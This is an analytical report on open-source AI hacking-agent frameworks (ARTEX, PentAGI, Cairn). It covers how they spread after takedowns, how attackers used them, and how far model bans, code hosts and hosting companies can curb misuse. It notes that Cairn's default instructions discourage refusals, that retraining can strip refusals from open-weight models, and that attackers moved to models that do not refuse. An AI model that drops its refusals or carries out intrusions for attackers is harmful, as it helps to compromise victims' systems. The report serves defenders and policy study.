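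The FBI also wants victims to report intrusions sooner. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes Countershift, a six-step FBI programme intended partly to simplify reporting, which the bureau's director promoted on 1 December. Faster reports would hardly have helped in the ConnectWise case, but Vapor Panda's campaign lasted 11 days, long enough that one victim's warning could have helped others.

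### ARTEX after its withdrawal

Autumn-27 removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October, 74 days after publishing it. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, quotes a statement in which the developer denied any connection to the attacks and called them "entirely counter to my original intent." Autumn-27 added that ARTEX would become closed source and updates would stop.

Between 1 June and 24 November, the security company Intezer found 8,427 ARTEX consoles that anyone on the internet could reach. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after 8 October.

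The withdrawal didn't stop ARTEX from spreading. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. By 24 November it had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars, about ten times as many stars as the original had gained in ten weeks.

It is harder to tell whether the withdrawal slowed the spread, sped it up or made no difference, because growth was already steep. By Intezer's figures, 831 consoles appeared before the removal. Fewer than 50 of them can date from August, so roughly 780 must have appeared between the start of September and 8 October, an average of about 150 a week. That is at least 15 times the August rate, so new consoles might have passed 1,000 a week even if Autumn-27 had left the code online.

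Publicity is another possible cause. Within six weeks of the removal, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and the FBI had published reports on ARTEX, from which potential users could learn that it worked. Other AI agents were spreading too. The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre said the number reachable from the internet had almost doubled since October. PentAGI and Cairn are a poor comparison because they were online before Intezer's count began and received less publicity.

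Intezer's total is also much larger than the number of attackers. The company counted a console again if it moved to another address, and many consoles belonged to researchers and red teams. About 4,200 were online in the last week of the data. The median console was reachable for eight days, which could fit either a short trial or an attacker who changes servers often.

TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported on 9 November that at least a tenth of about 1,400 exposed copies were in use alongside other malicious tools. The same share of the 4,200 would be about 420, probably including some run by red teams.

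The withdrawal left users without an official source for the code. People who download ARTEX now have to trust a stranger's copy, and the package with the hidden backdoor showed that this is risky. The risk may deter some cautious users, but other people can maintain the forks. For *I'm not going to remove the repository*, Cox (2026) asked several people who were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub about requests to take it down. The title appears to be one of the replies.

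### CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and Cairn

ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September. About two months later it ended the open version because of the misuse and removed it from GitHub. The project had more than 1,300 forks by then, and independent copies stayed online. ThreatBook warned users that these copies might not be safe.

By early December there were no reports that the developers of PentAGI or Cairn had done the same. Four Signals' *vxcontrol/pentagi* (2026), an automated news digest, listed PentAGI among the trending projects on GitHub on 12 September, so the code was still public after the first reported attacks. VXControl seems not to have commented publicly on the misuse. Removing the code now would probably achieve little, since PentAGI already had about 2,500 forks in July.

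In a post on X reproduced by Claims Journal, Cairn's author, who uses the name le1xia0, wrote that Cairn "was not designed for hacking attacks" and that harmful attacks were not the intention. The author acknowledged a message from Reuters but did not immediately answer its questions.

Cairn can work on problems outside security, but its developers present penetration testing as its first proven use. Zorz reports that Cairn's standard instructions discourage the model from refusing tasks. Honest testers may want this because refusals interrupt lawful work, but it also removes an obstacle for criminals. There is no report that the developers have changed these instructions.

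The code was probably still available in the autumn, because Unit 42's November report compared the attackers' fork with the public version. A new safeguard in the public version would not affect existing forks.

### Should such tools be public?

The main argument for publishing agentic frameworks is that defenders can use them too. A small organisation that can't afford a professional test could run PentAGI or Cairn on its own systems and fix what the agents find before an intruder finds it. Professionals also use these tools, as Snorre found on the open Cairn panels.

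Critics can reply that an organisation with no money for a test may also have nobody to sort out false positives or install the fixes. In the tests that Snorre saw, the testers had also left information about their clients' weaknesses where anyone could read it. But that is more an argument for safer default settings, such as PentAGI's, than for secrecy.

Supporters of publication also point out that nobody can recall copies of a released tool. What happened to ARTEX strongly supports this, and it is a good reason not to expect much from a late withdrawal. But the same fact counts against publishing a new tool, because developers should be more careful about a release they can't undo.

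The case against publication is that agentic frameworks reduce the skill an attacker needs. Italy's national response team, CSIRT Italia, warned that the frameworks give even loosely organised attackers a reach that used to require skilled people. Talos wrote that ARTEX's open release and its forks "almost certainly facilitated adoption" by different groups. Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks of its release, before most defenders could have learned to test their own systems with it.

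The hacker's attacks in the Reuters report are probably the best evidence for the concern about skill. The instructions to the agents were under 100 Chinese characters long, and successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours of the agents' time. In one case, after finding no weakness in a company's main application, the agents located a related control panel and reported running commands through a subtle flaw in it. Snorre, who has worked in security for nearly 30 years, was impressed.

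Even so, this hacker doesn't look like a beginner. The campaign closely matches the one that Snorre attributes to a group with 14 panels. That group fed tasks to Cairn automatically and had checked beforehand that the targeted shops accepted orders. Someone who knows exactly what to ask for can give short instructions, and a beginner might get much less from the same program.

Supporters of publication can also argue that attackers would build their own tools anyway. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign built its own, and attackers have less need for a specialised framework as general coding agents improve.

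Convenience matters even to attackers who can build their own tools. Vapor Panda's first known AI tool was ARTEX, a ready-made program. This suggests that publishing a tool can lead even an experienced group to adopt AI sooner, although Vapor Panda might have found another tool if ARTEX had not existed.

A developer could also offer a framework only as a hosted service and check who its customers are. It could then close an attacker's account, which is impossible once the code is public. But a hosted service would exclude testers who work on closed networks and some of the poorer organisations that open publication is meant to help. It also would not restrict PentAGI, Cairn and ARTEX, which are already in circulation.

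### What model providers and code hosts can do

A company that runs its own model can see users' requests and close their accounts. During the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. A ban can interrupt an operation, and the provider's records can help investigators find the victims.

The provider first has to recognise the misuse, although a lawful tester's requests may look almost identical to an attacker's. Honest testers may move to models with less monitoring if the provider blocks too many of these requests, but if it blocks too few, attackers can keep working until someone notices a pattern across many requests.

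A ban also covers only one company's service, and the frameworks make it easy to switch to another. In the Cairn campaign that Unit 42 investigated, 13 operations used the Chinese model GLM 5.2 and 12 used versions of DeepSeek. Neither model family refused the work. Account bans by Western providers would not have affected any of these 25 operations.

DeepSeek and GLM are also available as open-weight models, so their developers can't monitor or ban people who run downloaded copies. A downloaded model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but whoever runs it can retrain it to remove them. If the attackers used hosted services instead, which is possible, the companies running those services could have monitored or banned them.

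Bans have the most effect when the monitored models are much better than the open ones. In Conde and colleagues' test, PentAGI did best with Claude Sonnet, so losing access to Claude would have made the tool less effective for an attacker. The hacker in the Reuters report appeared to use both DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic could have blocked the hacker's access to Claude Code, but the hacker could have continued using DeepSeek.

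Code hosts have a similar problem with copies. Autumn-27, not GitHub, took down the original ARTEX. The English translation was still on GitHub in late November, and people forked it about every two minutes on 20 November. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, whose investigators had linked ARTEX to the ConnectWise compromise. GitHub could make ARTEX harder for casual users to find by removing the most popular copies, but people could upload it again or move it elsewhere. Removal would also hinder defenders who study the code to learn how to detect it.

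Companies that rent out servers can interrupt attacks more directly. The group with 14 Cairn panels ran most of them through a single hosting network, so one company may have been able to disconnect much of the operation. Snorre withheld the panels' addresses until someone could take them offline, because the panels showed the victims' passwords and weaknesses. An operator whose server is taken offline can rent another, but loses access to any records that were only on the old one.
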